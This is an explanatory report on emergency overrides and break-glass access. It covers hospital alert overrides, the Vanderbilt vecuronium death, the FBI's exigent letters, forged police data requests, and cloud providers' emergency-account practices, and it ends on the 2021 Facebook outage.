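The hospital evidence for habituation is suggestive at best. The drift toward the two-click option in Buenos Aires is consistent with habituation but has another possible explanation. The fading effect of the Philadelphia drug block is also consistent with it, but clinicians there may have learned how to get around the block. User B in Porto gave the same reason from the start, so it can't have deteriorated.

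The published studies compare totals by month or year, which mix experienced users with new ones. Hospitals could test habituation better by checking whether each person answers the warning faster with every exposure and slows down again after a holiday. They may already have the data, if their logs record when the warning appeared and when the user answered.

### Nearly every medication alert gets overridden

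Prescribers override drug alerts at much higher rates, though these rates alone don't show habituation. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* counted 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, of which prescribers overrode 98.9%. Even when the recorded reaction was life-threatening, they overrode 98.5%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020.

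However, many of these alerts were not worth following. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* cites override rates of up to 90% and attributes them to low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases. More than half of the allergy alerts in 2023 concerned opioids, and itching was the most common reaction that prompted the overridden alerts. A doctor who overrides such an alert for a patient in severe pain may have read it carefully and made the right decision.

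An override may not mean that the doctor rejected the advice. In the Saudi hospital, the two most common reasons doctors gave were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27%). If those doctors did what they said, about 60% of the overrides followed the alert's recommendation. The software counted them as overrides because the prescription went ahead.

The rate for life-threatening allergies differed by only 0.4 percentage points, which is harder to excuse because one would expect prescribers to stop more often for those alerts. Either the allergy records were so unreliable that severity hardly mattered, or prescribers had stopped distinguishing between the alerts. The two may be connected, since people who see mostly useless alerts have good reason to stop reading them.

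A narrower alert, studied in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, did better. It warns prescribers about patients whose genes make them break down certain common painkillers slowly. The alert appeared only 2,361 times from 2020 to 2024, and prescribers overrode it 37% of the time. The yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40%, with no upward trend. Prescribers as a group don't seem to have become more likely to override this rare, patient-specific alert over the five years, though individual doctors may have.

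### When someone else pays the cost

A person can read every warning and still decide to override. A doctor who overrides avoids a delay or a phone call right away. If the override was a mistake, the harm usually falls on the patient or the hospital, perhaps weeks later, and the doctor may never hear about it. Most overrides cause no visible harm, so people learn from experience to see overriding as safe.

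Users in the hospital logs seem to choose the override that takes the least effort. At Sørlandet, the emergency override took more effort than the ordinary one and accounted for only about one exception in 190. Effort may not be the reason, however, because users who had stopped reading the window would also take the quickest way through it, and most users in the logs probably had no emergency to declare.

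To tell the two explanations apart, a hospital would have to change one thing at a time. A new window design should affect people who have stopped looking at the window, but make little difference to people who have weighed the consequences. The second group should respond instead to a warning from their manager, and how strongly they respond depends on their chance of being caught and on the penalty.

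None of the three hospital studies includes such a test. The Porto study came closest with its weekly emails to superiors, but user B's unchanged behavior could mean either that warnings don't work or that B never received a warning.

### What colleagues get away with

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for what happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how engineers found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. The design did not allow for such damage, but each time the shuttle came back safely, the engineers accepted a little more of it as normal. They mostly followed NASA's procedures and didn't think they were being reckless.

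A new nurse sees experienced colleagues override access controls, sees that nobody objects, and learns that this is how the ward works. Unlike individual habituation, this may happen before the nurse has seen the warning even once. It also doesn't depend on a personal calculation, since the nurse may not think there is anything to weigh up.

If this is right, teams with similar patients and rules should have different override rates. The genetic painkiller alerts appear to fit, since emergency doctors overrode 4% of them and family and internal medicine doctors overrode 52%. But that gap may instead reflect whether the patients had taken such a painkiller before. Prescribers overrode 60% of the 1,412 alerts for patients who had, and 37 of the other 949, or about 4%.

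Family doctors probably see more patients who have taken these drugs for years without trouble, and may reasonably keep prescribing them. The published table does not break down each specialty by earlier use, so it's impossible to say how much difference between teams would remain after accounting for it. The Sørlandet figures have the same problem, because secretaries and surgeons have different work as well as different colleagues.

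Tracking staff who change wards would be a better way to test whether colleagues influence override rates. If a nurse's rate moves toward the new ward's rate while the patients and drugs stay similar, colleagues are probably influencing it. Hospitals could check this by matching their override logs with staff rotas.

For now, gaps in the rules best explain why there are so many overrides, because the logs record the legitimate work that people were trying to do. Habituation plausibly explains why warnings and the reasons people enter become less useful afterwards. These causes also reinforce one another. When a rule fits the work badly, staff see a warning on every shift and stop reading it, and new staff learn to click through.

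### The death of Charlene Murphey

All four explanations came up in some form in a criminal case against a nurse in Nashville. On December 26, 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, was waiting for a full-body scan. She had arrived two days earlier with a brain bleed and was improving. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her, so a doctor ordered Versed, a sedative.

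Federal inspectors visited in late 2018 and reconstructed what happened next in the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018). The order entered the system at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist approved it at 2:49. At 2:59 a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, used an override to take a different drug, vecuronium, from the unit's automated medicine cabinet. Vecuronium paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing.

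Vaught was helping wherever the unit needed her that day while also training a new colleague. She searched for Versed under Murphey's name by typing "VE", but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. When she didn't find it, she "triggered an override" (*In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*, KFF Health News), which gave her access to a much larger range of drugs. She typed "VE" again and took the first result.

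The override skipped the pharmacist's check and the link between the drug and the patient's order. Vaught didn't need an override to get the right drug, because a pharmacist had approved it ten minutes earlier. There was also no emergency, since the scan could have been postponed. Nobody had ordered vecuronium for Murphey, so an override limited to the drugs on Murphey's order would have excluded it.

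Several other safeguards also failed, though the override hadn't disabled them. A red box on the screen warned that overrides were for urgent orders. Terry Bosen, the hospital's medication safety director, testified that the screen also showed a pop-up about paralyzing drugs, NewsChannel 5 reported. The vial's cap carried a similar warning. Vecuronium is a powder that must be mixed with liquid, whereas Versed comes as a liquid. Vaught read the mixing instructions but did not check the name again.

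The scanning department did not yet have the barcode system that might have caught the mismatch. Vaught gave the injection and left without monitoring Murphey, whom staff found unresponsive around half an hour after Vaught took the drug from the cabinet. Murphey died the next day. ECRI, a patient safety organization, notes that the visible warnings "were either ignored or not perceived", and nobody can now tell from the records which it was.

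### How normal were overrides at Vanderbilt?

Vaught told the state nursing board that staff used cabinet overrides every day and that "you couldn't get a bag of fluids" without one. According to Becker's Hospital Review, she said Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days. She also said the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get around delays while it was changing its records system.

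Other staff supported part of this at the trial. Ethan Gulley, a former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution, said all the nurses had delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to avoid them. Leanna Craft, a nurse educator on the unit, said it was common to override because of delays (Advisory Board, 2022). Bosen disagreed about the timing and said the technical problems had ended weeks before Murphey's death, according to a University of Florida case summary (2022). Vanderbilt has never confirmed or denied that overrides were widespread.

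These accounts don't include an override rate, and Vaught had an interest in showing that everyone used overrides. But colleagues who were not on trial described the same practice. If Vaught's figure of 20 is roughly right, nurses on the unit regularly saw a warning about urgent orders while doing routine work.

Which explanation fits depends on when the cabinet delays ended, which is disputed. If the cabinets were still causing delays, nurses were overriding because the normal route didn't work. If the delays had ended, nurses kept overriding after the reason was gone, as habituation or colleagues' example would predict. In either case, the search box was also a problem, because it didn't show Versed to someone typing the name on the order. If managers really told nurses to override, the practice was more a part of hospital policy than a deviation from it.

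### Who was to blame?

Prosecutors treated the override as a reckless act that supported the charge of reckless homicide. Assistant District Attorney Chad Jackson told the court there were "multiple chances for RaDonda Vaught to just pay attention". Her lawyer, Peter Strianse, argued that she couldn't have been reckless if she believed she had the right drug, and that Vanderbilt was using her as a scapegoat.

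Vaught reported her mistake immediately. According to the federal investigation, the hospital did not report it to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to. The hospital fired Vaught and reached a settlement that barred Murphey's family from discussing the death publicly. The error came to light after an anonymous tip.

A Tennessee Bureau of Investigation agent testified that the state health department believed Vanderbilt carried "a heavy burden of responsibility", KFF Health News reported. The department took no action against the hospital because, according to one of its lawyers, it could punish an error only if it amounted to gross negligence. It also closed Vaught's case without action at first, but later reversed that decision, and she lost her license.

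Patient Safety Solutions reports that in March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of gross neglect of an impaired adult and negligent homicide but acquitted her of reckless homicide. She received three years of probation, according to EBSCO's *RaDonda Vaught homicide case*. The acquittal doesn't show that the jury considered the override acceptable, since juries don't give reasons.

Bruce Lambert, a patient safety expert at Northwestern University, called Vaught's mistake "a classic wrong-drug error" in Fortune (2022) and said it raised questions about cabinets, alerts, overrides and monitoring. That seems fair. Common use of overrides doesn't explain why Vaught failed to read the vial or stay with the patient. But there was a separate problem, which her failures don't explain, in that a nurse fetching a sedative a pharmacist had already approved ended up choosing from a list that included paralyzing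 drugs. Punishing Vaught left that problem in place for the next nurse.

By March 2018, Vanderbilt had removed vecuronium from the drugs staff could take from the cabinets by override. It kept rocuronium, another paralyzing drug, because staff need it quickly to put a breathing tube into a patient in an emergency. The inspectors criticized the hospital for not adding safeguards to the paralyzing drugs that remained. On November 1, 2018, they asked a pharmacist on Murphey's old unit to demonstrate the override. When the pharmacist typed "RO" and selected rocuronium, the drawer opened.

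## What happens when people claim an emergency that does not exist?

Most of the hospital overrides described so far were for legitimate work. Misuse is harder to find in hospital logs, partly because employees often don't need an override to snoop. In Buenos Aires, for example, staff could once open any record without claiming an emergency.

False emergencies are easier to document when one organization has to ask another for data, because either side may keep the paperwork. Two such cases involve records held by American phone and internet companies. In one, FBI staff claimed urgency to avoid their own agency's approval process, and in the other, criminals pretended to be police.

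### The FBI's exigent letters

US law generally bars phone companies from giving customers' records to the government. In terrorism and espionage cases, the FBI can get them with a national security letter, in which a senior official certifies that the records are relevant to an authorized investigation. The records show which numbers called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

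According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), an agent normally needed four approvals for one of these letters: from a supervisor, an assistant head of the field office, the office's chief lawyer and finally the head of the office, who signed it.

The law also had an emergency exception that let a phone company release records if it reasonably believed that someone was in immediate danger of death or serious injury. FBI staff knew about this exception and had a separate kind of letter for it.

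Exigent (urgent) letters were a third route, which the law did not provide for, and they required one signature. The standard wording cited "exigent circumstances" and said that prosecutors already had a subpoena request for the records and would serve the subpoena as soon as possible. In most cases, nobody had requested one.

The practice grew out of a reasonable arrangement. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a phone company placed an analyst in the FBI's New York office, where he could look up records immediately. Federal prosecutors worked in the same office, so agents could quickly get a grand jury subpoena to give him. The prosecutors later moved out, and from November 2002 agents gave the analyst a letter as a "placeholder" and served the subpoena afterwards.

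Some of the New York staff and one of the company's analysts later moved to the Communications Analysis Unit, a new unit at FBI headquarters, and brought the letters with them. Glenn Rogers, the unit's first permanent chief, said he heard about the letters from a phone company analyst during a bomb threat in May 2003. The analyst told him that lawyers had approved them for use in New York, but Rogers did not find out which lawyers. New staff learned the practice from colleagues, and some assumed it was lawful because everyone else was doing it.

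The unit issued 70 letters in 2003, 323 in 2004, 294 in 2005 and 35 in 2006, or 722 in all. Three supervisory agents signed nearly half of them. Other FBI staff signed at least 76 more, and the true total is probably higher, since one New York supervisor thought he had signed 50 or 60 and investigators could find only 19. In its first report on the subject, in 2007, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General had counted a similar number, at least 739 letters by December 2005.

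### Who checked whether it was urgent?

The FBI did not assign anyone to check exigent letters, and no supervisor reviewed them. For much of the period, the unit had no written guidance on when staff could use one. Staff did not have to describe the emergency, name the investigation or keep a copy of the letter.

Rogers said he told his staff that a letter was authorized if the person asking called the matter exigent and promised a subpoena or national security letter later. By "exigent" he meant "rapidly moving events" that needed immediate attention, which could describe a lot of police work. He told investigators that he did not mean a threat of death or serious injury.

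The phone companies held the records and the law barred them from releasing them, so they could have been a check. But by then three companies had employees in the unit's open-plan office. These employees had FBI email accounts, attended unit meetings and went to happy hours with the agents. They often drafted the letters themselves, and one analyst had a desktop icon that produced the form. Agents sometimes signed the letters after they had received the records.

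Each side relied on the other. One agent, who signed 139 letters, knew the statement about subpoenas was inaccurate but assumed the companies' lawyers had approved the wording. The companies' employees said they cared only that some legal paperwork would follow.

Three agents who together signed 114 letters told investigators that they had raised concerns with Rogers and that he told them to carry on. Rogers did not recall this. Another agent said he was mainly afraid that "something would blow up in the U.S." if he didn't respond aggressively to requests. That fear, understandable so soon after 2001, doesn't explain why he had to sign a false statement about a subpoena.

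Once the letters were routine, staff found even quicker ways to get records. The Inspector General told Congress that they asked by email, by phone, in person and on post-it notes for records on at least 3,500 numbers (Fine (2010), *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*). They also took "sneak peeks", in which a phone company employee looked up a number and described its records, or let an agent read them off the screen. One company's analyst did this every day.

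### Was this overuse or misuse?

It was both, and the letters gave almost no way to tell which was which.

Many of the FBI's false emergency claims resembled overuse. Agents were mostly working on terrorism cases and could probably have obtained many of the same records with a national security letter. The FBI later reviewed the phone numbers listed in the exigent letters and in some after-the-fact paperwork, and Fine reports that it purged the records for nearly 20% of them.

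That suggests the other 80% or so had some connection to an investigation, but the test was easy to pass because the FBI sorted the records itself, years later, and could keep any record that it matched to an investigation. It could therefore have kept records that an agent had no good reason to request at the time. Even where the purpose was legitimate, the method broke the law, so these letters were more serious than a hospital clerk picking the wrong reason from a list.

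One letter was plainly misuse. During an investigation into a leak to the press, an agent in the unit signed an exigent letter for the phone records of reporters at the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. Federal rules required the Attorney General's approval, which nobody had obtained. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the agent running the case said he had never told the signer there was an emergency, and the signer didn't recall hearing of one from anyone else. The reporters' records stayed in an FBI database for more than three years.

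Nearly all the unit's letters used the same two sentences, so an auditor who had only the letter about the reporters could not have told whether its claim of urgency was weaker than the claim in a letter about a bomb threat.

### Why it lasted four years

FBI lawyers learned about the letters in late 2004, and one of them concluded that the practice did not comply with the law. Over the next two years, the lawyers advised the unit to limit the letters to true emergencies and to get proper national security letters promptly. They also offered to assign people to speed up the normal route, which could have removed much of the reason for bypassing it, but the unit never accepted the offer. The lawyers did not stop the practice, and in 2006 they approved continued use of the letters with revised wording.

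By then the unit had a backlog of records with no supporting legal paperwork. It asked other FBI offices to open investigations so that the FBI could issue national security letters after the fact. Those offices often resisted, because the unit gave them too little information to justify an investigation, and sometimes did not tell them that the FBI already had the records.

In 2006, counterterrorism officials signed 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover records that the FBI already held, in some cases for more than three years. The officials did not disclose this in any of the letters, and the law did not allow retroactive approval anyway. The same attitude was on open display in a 2004 FBI training video, in which an agent who has already obtained some phone records asks a colleague for a national security letter "to cover the books".

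An after-the-fact review is supposed to let somebody object. The people producing this paperwork wanted to justify access that had already happened, so they had little reason to find any of it wrong.

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, which is outside the FBI, discovered the exigent letters during a review of national security letters that Congress had ordered. Because the FBI had kept so few records, investigators subpoenaed copies from the phone companies. They also drew a random sample of 88 letters. For the first 25 they examined, they could not confirm that any subpoena request had gone to prosecutors beforehand.

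The FBI banned the letters in March 2007, the month the first report came out. It issued clear guidance on real emergencies, trained its staff and moved the phone companies' employees out of its offices. Justice Department prosecutors declined to charge anyone. Fine describes the FBI's earlier attempts to correct the problem as "deficient, ill-conceived, and poorly executed" but credits it with significant corrective steps after 2007.

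### Forged emergency data requests

The legal exception for danger to life also lets internet companies help police quickly. In an emergency data request, police ask a company to hand over customer information immediately, without the additional reviews a normal request would go through. Even an hour's delay may be too long if someone is about to be killed.

Criminals have exploited the exception by impersonating police. According to Bloomberg reporting summarized by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they used fraudulent requests to trick companies including Meta, Apple, Google and Twitter into handing over sensitive customer data. Law enforcement officials and industry investigators told Bloomberg that criminals used the data to hack victims' accounts and to extort women and minors, sometimes for sexually explicit material. Google said it had uncovered a fraudulent request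 in 2021 from people posing as government officials.

The main weakness is that companies treat a police or government email address as evidence of who is writing. A criminal who has taken over a real officer's account passes that test because the address is genuine. A company that accepts requests from thousands of police forces also depends on the security of every one of them, including small forces in other countries.

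The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned in November 2024 that the practice was growing. It describes a small market on criminal forums:

- In August 2023, someone offered to teach others how to make such requests for $100.
- In March 2024, a known criminal claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries.
- In August 2024, another was selling government email accounts, along with guidance on emergency requests and stolen subpoena documents.

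Some of this may be boasting, since criminals exaggerate what they have for sale. The FBI notice does not include the number of forged requests that companies answered, so the damage is hard to estimate.

The notice includes one forged request that failed, which was sent to PayPal and refused. A criminal posted photos of it in March 2024. It was presented as a request under a treaty by which countries help each other gather evidence, and it cited a child trafficking investigation, with a case number and a legal code. Other requests in late 2023 included a statement that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company responded immediately.

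That threat makes refusing difficult, because a refusal may leave someone in danger if the request is real. The employee has to decide quickly, and may hand a victim's details to a blackmailer by believing a false request.

### Checking the sender and checking the emergency

The FBI advises companies to look for doctored signatures and logos, and to check whether the legal codes cited match the country the request comes from. A foreign police force shouldn't attach an American subpoena, for example. These checks catch careless forgeries, but a careful criminal with a stolen template can pass them.

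The FBI also recommends contacting the sender and the authority the request claims to come from. Contacting the authority matters more, because a reply to a hacked account goes to the criminal, who will confirm the request. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, recommended that companies make confirmation callbacks a policy and push police to use dedicated portals, where companies can better spot account takeovers, Android Authority reported. A callback works best if the company looks up the phone number independently.

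Kodex, which handles police requests for technology companies, checks the sender and the emergency separately. Krebs on Security (2022) describes a system that rates each police body on its history of valid requests. A client company can see whether the sender has approached other Kodex clients, how old the email address is and which internet addresses the sender used. When a first-time sender claims an emergency, Kodex lets the request through with a warning that it has verified the email address but is still trying to verify the emergency.

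This compromise is sensible because the company can act at once if it has to, while knowing which part of the claim remains unproven. But the portal can't remove the underlying problem. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that by November 2024, sellers were claiming to offer hacked or fraudulently created accounts on a portal meant to verify police requests.

Police impersonation in general has continued. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) reports nearly 61,000 complaints between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion. Those scams target individuals, so these figures don't show whether companies have become better at spotting forged data requests. But the callers apply similar pressure. They are urgent and aggressive, and they tell victims not to talk to their families, banks or the police, who are most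 likely to notice the fraud.

### Insiders and outsiders need different checks

The FBI agents were insiders who stretched a permission they partly had. The forgers are outsiders who imitate somebody else's permission. A check that works well on one can miss the other completely:

| Check | FBI agent with no emergency | Criminal using a hacked police account |
|---|---|---|
| Is the email address or login genuine? | Passes | Passes |
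| Does the named officer confirm the request, on an independently found number? | Passes | Fails |
| Does someone else confirm the emergency? | Fails | Fails |
| Can an auditor question the user afterwards? | Yes | Only the officer whose account it was |

Auditing the reasons given for an override is a suitable check on insiders. The FBI agents signed their own names and stayed in their jobs, so a reviewer could have compared each claim with a case file. This would have required the FBI to record the emergency and the related investigation at the time, and to assign the review to someone with no stake in the result. The FBI did neither, although the information would have fit in two lines on the form.

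An audit does much less against an outsider. By the time a reviewer reads the request, the criminal has the data, and the officer named in the log is innocent. The company has to verify the sender and the claim before it releases anything, or at least release as little as the emergency requires.

Confirming the emergency is the only check in the table that would stop both the agent and the forger, but it is the slowest and needs someone who is available at any hour and knows something about the case. The FBI's phone company analysts were on call around the clock and could have asked what the emergency was, but their job was to provide records quickly, and asking would have slowed them down.

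A stolen password makes an outsider look like an insider. If someone used a doctor's login to open a genetic report in Porto, the weekly summary would list the doctor as the user. The theft could still come to light if the doctor's superior asked about the report, because the doctor would know nothing about it. Companies could similarly use a separate contact to tell a police force about every emergency request they answer that was made in its name. The notice would come too late to protect the first victim, but the force could shut down the hacked account before the criminal used it again.

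## How do operations teams arrange emergency access to production systems?

A production system is the set of live servers, databases and settings that customers are using, rather than a copy for testing. Engineers need access to it to install software, change settings and work out why something has broken. A mistyped command can delete customers' data or take the service down, so companies limit who can access production and what they can do there.

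An outage creates pressure to bypass those limits, because customers can't use the service and the person who could fix it may be waiting for an approval, or for a login page that is itself broken. The emergency is usually real, unlike many of those in the FBI's exigent letters, but people in a hurry make more mistakes. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of the Google book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues ask engineers how many of the commands they type during an outage could make it worse with a single typo.

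### How an engineer gets into Google's servers

Google describes its arrangement in *How Google protects its production services*, last updated in June 2024. Automation is supposed to make most changes. When a person has to step in, they can get access by several routes, and those that give broader access need more justification.

The narrowest form of emergency access is a safe proxy, a tool that runs only commands from a fixed list on the engineer's behalf. The engineer can run harmless commands without approval, such as one that lists how much computing capacity a service is using. A second authorized person must approve any command that deletes files or shuts down a service. Anyone who steals the engineer's account faces the same restrictions.

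Some teams can't predict which commands they will need. Their machines run a small program that accepts any command, but only from a proxy that a security team controls. The proxy checks each command against detailed rules. In a situation nobody planned for, a colleague has to approve the command before it runs.

An engineer who needs more access than a proxy allows can request temporary membership of the role that controls a service. The engineer is normally only "eligible" for the role, with none of its powers. The engineer must give a business reason for the request, and a second person must approve it. The membership then expires, typically in less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must be an ongoing production emergency.

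In an emergency, Google's reliability engineers can also open a shell session and type commands directly on a machine. This too requires a reason and an approval, and Google logs a complete transcript of the session.

Google lets a person act alone only during a lockout, when staff can't get into their own systems by the usual routes. For lockouts, the company creates special login keys through a separate audited process and stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware. It also keeps full logs of the sessions that use these keys.

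Most of what Google calls emergency access therefore still includes a check by another person. Only the lockout keys let someone skip approval immediately, as doctors in Porto could by clicking through the warning.

At Google, a security team audits every grant of temporary access to the most critical services, which the company calls foundational. Grants for other roles are audited periodically. In both cases, the aim is to build a proper tool for whatever the engineer had to do, so that the next grant is unnecessary. The Buenos Aires hospital planned a similar use for the reasons its staff typed.

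This is Google's own account, and it describes a goal as well as current practice. Google notes that individual services often have unique requirements and may take longer to adopt the strictest controls.

### What the second person adds

Multi-party authorization requires a second authorized person to approve an action before it goes ahead. It can catch mistakes, and it forces an attacker to take over two people's accounts or get a harmful request past a reviewer.

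Approval is a stronger check when the approver can see what the colleague intends to do. An approver can judge a request to restart one particular server, but granting a day's membership of a powerful role means accepting whatever the colleague does with it. Barrett and colleagues prefer narrow approvals where possible, but see broad ones as a useful break-glass mechanism for very unusual actions that have no workflow of their own.

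Approvers also have to be able to refuse requests. Barrett and colleagues write that if the people involved can't say no, the system "is of little value". An engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, or from somebody standing over their desk. The phone company employees who sat in the FBI's office were in a similar position. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit all approvals of a certain type or a percentage of them.

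Approval by a second person also has a technical weakness. Large organizations tend to give everyone the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one can probably break into the approver's too. For very risky operations, Google therefore makes the requester confirm the action on a specially secured phone, which it calls three-factor authorization. This protects against an attacker who controls the desktop computers, but not against a dishonest employee, who can confirm their own request, so it works best alongside approval by a second person.

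Requiring a second person to approve emergency access works only if someone suitable is awake. A company with engineers on call in several countries can usually find a second person at three in the morning, but a firm with one administrator can't. The requirement can also cause a lockout. Microsoft's guidance on emergency accounts describes an organization whose administrators must all activate their privileges before using them. Activation needs approval, and because nobody has chosen any approvers, the default approvers are administrators whose privileges are already active. No administrator has active privileges, so nobody can approve a request.

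### What an emergency session leaves in the log

Safe proxies and other narrow tools produce good audit records because each entry describes one action. A log might show that an engineer installed a particular settings file, along with the file's digital fingerprint. An auditor can compare that fingerprint with the one for the version that colleagues approved.

An interactive session is much harder to check. Barrett and colleagues note that a record of someone opening a session doesn't show what they did in it. A knowledgeable insider can easily get around many of the tools that record commands. Even a full transcript may be hard to audit, because some programs redraw the whole screen and the auditor has to replay the session to understand it. An engineer may also run several sessions over one connection, which interleaves their records.

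This makes the transcripts that Google keeps of its emergency and lockout sessions less reassuring. Google also runs typed commands through software that looks for malicious behavior, but the company calls such detection "inherently reactive and vulnerable to evasion and obfuscation".

After an outage, there is usually plenty of evidence of why an engineer needed access, but auditors still have to find out what else the engineer did while they had it. Hospital audits had roughly the opposite problem. The Porto log shows exactly which report a doctor opened, but an auditor can't tell whether the doctor needed it.

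### Team reviews and ticket numbers

At Google, emergency access is often reviewed by the user's own teammates. A reliability team might use its weekly meeting to go through all the overrides from the past week's on-call shift. Barrett and colleagues give two reasons for this. Teammates know the work, so they can notice when someone keeps overriding to reach an unusual resource that person probably doesn't need. Having to explain overrides to the team every week also encourages people to use the narrow tools, or improve them, instead.

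Friends who audit each other may go easy on each other. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that outside auditors also have a conflict of interest, since they may want the company to hire them again. Google tends to use a central team to look for intruders, because an attacker might do one slightly odd thing in each of several teams, and no single team would see the pattern. The central team can also set tripwires that few other employees know about.

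A central team can't know everyone's work, so it needs reasons it can check without asking. Google uses structured justification, in which the reason refers to a record in another system, such as a bug report or a customer's support case. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details and cites a case number, software can check that the case exists and that the same customer filed it. In Buenos Aires, by contrast, staff typed over a million free-text reasons in a year, and about half were unreadable to anyone else.

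Barrett and colleagues say structured justification was key to scaling up Google's audits, though they don't give figures for how many improper accesses it caught. It probably works best against idle snooping, because a curious employee has no case number for a celebrity or an ex-partner. It works less well against someone who can open a ticket themselves. A valid ticket also doesn't show that the employee needed to read every record they opened. During an outage the ticket system may be down as well, so an emergency route that requires a valid ticket could also lock responders out.

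All of these methods need a culture that supports auditing to keep working. Without one, Barrett and colleagues warn, reviews can become "rubber stamps" and override use "an everyday occurrence". Their warning is based on engineers' experience at one company, not on measurements, but the hospital logs from Norway and Argentina fit it closely.

### Emergency accounts in cloud services

Most companies rent computing from Google, Microsoft or Amazon instead of running their own data centers. Their staff usually log in through single sign-on, where one service (the identity provider) verifies each employee's identity for many systems. This is convenient and makes it easy to remove people who leave. But if the identity provider fails, or somebody misconfigures it, every administrator may lose access at the same time.

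In that situation, emergency accounts let staff log in directly to the cloud service, without going through the identity provider. Google and Microsoft give similar advice about these accounts on most points.

| | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | Two to five for most organizations | Two or more |
| Proof of identity | Password and a physical security key | Passkey or digital certificate |
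| Access policies, such as rules about devices | Exempt at least one account | Exempt all the accounts from policies that could block them |
| Storage | Physical vaults in several offices, with passwords and keys in different places | Fireproof safes in separate places |
| Alerts | Any login, failed login or password change | Any login |

An organization needs more than one emergency account in case somebody loses the password or breaks the security key, but having too many is dangerous because each one has complete control over the organization's cloud systems. Google advises against keeping the passwords in a password manager. It also advises against changing them automatically, because the software that changed them would need the same complete control and would attract attackers.

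Microsoft's emergency accounts have permanent administrator powers, while Google gives its own engineers temporary memberships. Microsoft's accounts need permanent powers because waiting for an approval could leave them stuck in the situation they are supposed to fix. The safe, the security key and the alert protect them instead.

By default, Microsoft recommends that these accounts not belong to any individual, so that access doesn't depend on one person being available. As a result, the organization may need a source other than the log to find out who opened the safe. Microsoft also gives the option of a personal emergency account for each administrator, which it says promotes accountability.

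After any use of an emergency account, Microsoft wants a review team to decide whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and then compare what the person did with what they were authorized to do. This should be manageable, since a single login triggers the alert and there should be very few such logins.

Microsoft also advises organizations to test the accounts at least every 90 days, and whenever IT staff leave or change jobs. The tests include logging in, doing an administrative task and updating the list of people who may use the accounts. They should also confirm that the alert works, which is easy to overlook when an account is rarely used.

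Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends in *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* that staff handle most incidents with temporary privileges, which they request and someone approves. Break-glass access is for times when the normal login system is unavailable. The examples in AWS's *Break glass access* include an attack on the identity provider and a disaster in which the organization loses its entire cloud team.

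Amazon's guide to *Emergency access* explains one such route in more detail. Many customers log in through IAM Identity Center, an Amazon service that relies on the customer's identity provider. If Identity Center fails, staff can use a prepared connection straight from the identity provider to their AWS accounts. This works only if the identity provider is still running, so Amazon points customers who don't want to depend on it to a separate break-glass setup. An organization that built only the first route might not realize until its identity provider failed that the route didn't cover that failure.

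### Should emergency accounts need multi-factor login?

Multi-factor login requires proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. It is one of the best defenses against stolen passwords, but in a natural disaster or a cell network outage, an administrator may not be able to receive the code.

For years, the usual advice was to exempt emergency accounts and accept the risk. According to Practical 365's *Lifeline or liability*, earlier recommendations for Microsoft's cloud amounted to little more than keeping two administrator accounts exempt from both access policies and multi-factor login, which left the organization's most powerful accounts with less login protection than any others.

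Microsoft has since ended the exemption. It says break-glass accounts must also use multi-factor login because they pose the same risk as any other account if an attacker gets hold of them, and that customers can't opt out. The requirement began with Microsoft's main administration websites in October 2024. Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication* (2025) reports that it reached all Azure portal customers in March 2025. A second phase, covering command-line tools and other software that changes cloud resources, started in October 2025, though customers could postpone it until July 2026 at the latest. Microsoft also points to Amazon's plan to tighten its own multi-factor rules in 2024.

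Passkeys and certificates suit emergency access because they don't need a phone signal or a particular employee's phone. A security key in a safe still works during a cell network outage. Microsoft advises using a different sign-in method from the one administrators use every day, so that a single failure doesn't disable both.

The change is still a risk for anyone who set up emergency accounts under the old advice and hasn't checked them since. Those accounts may have only a password, and their owners may not find out until an outage. Microsoft can temporarily lift the second-phase requirement, but an administrator with full powers has to ask for this, which could be hard if all of a company's administrators are locked out.

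### Facebook's emergency route went down with the network

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for much of the day. According to Facebook's report, quoted the next day on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2021), a command run during routine maintenance disconnected the company's whole backbone, the network linking its data centers. The command was meant to assess the backbone's capacity. Facebook had a tool for auditing such commands, but a bug stopped it from blocking this one, according to a summary by BTW Media.

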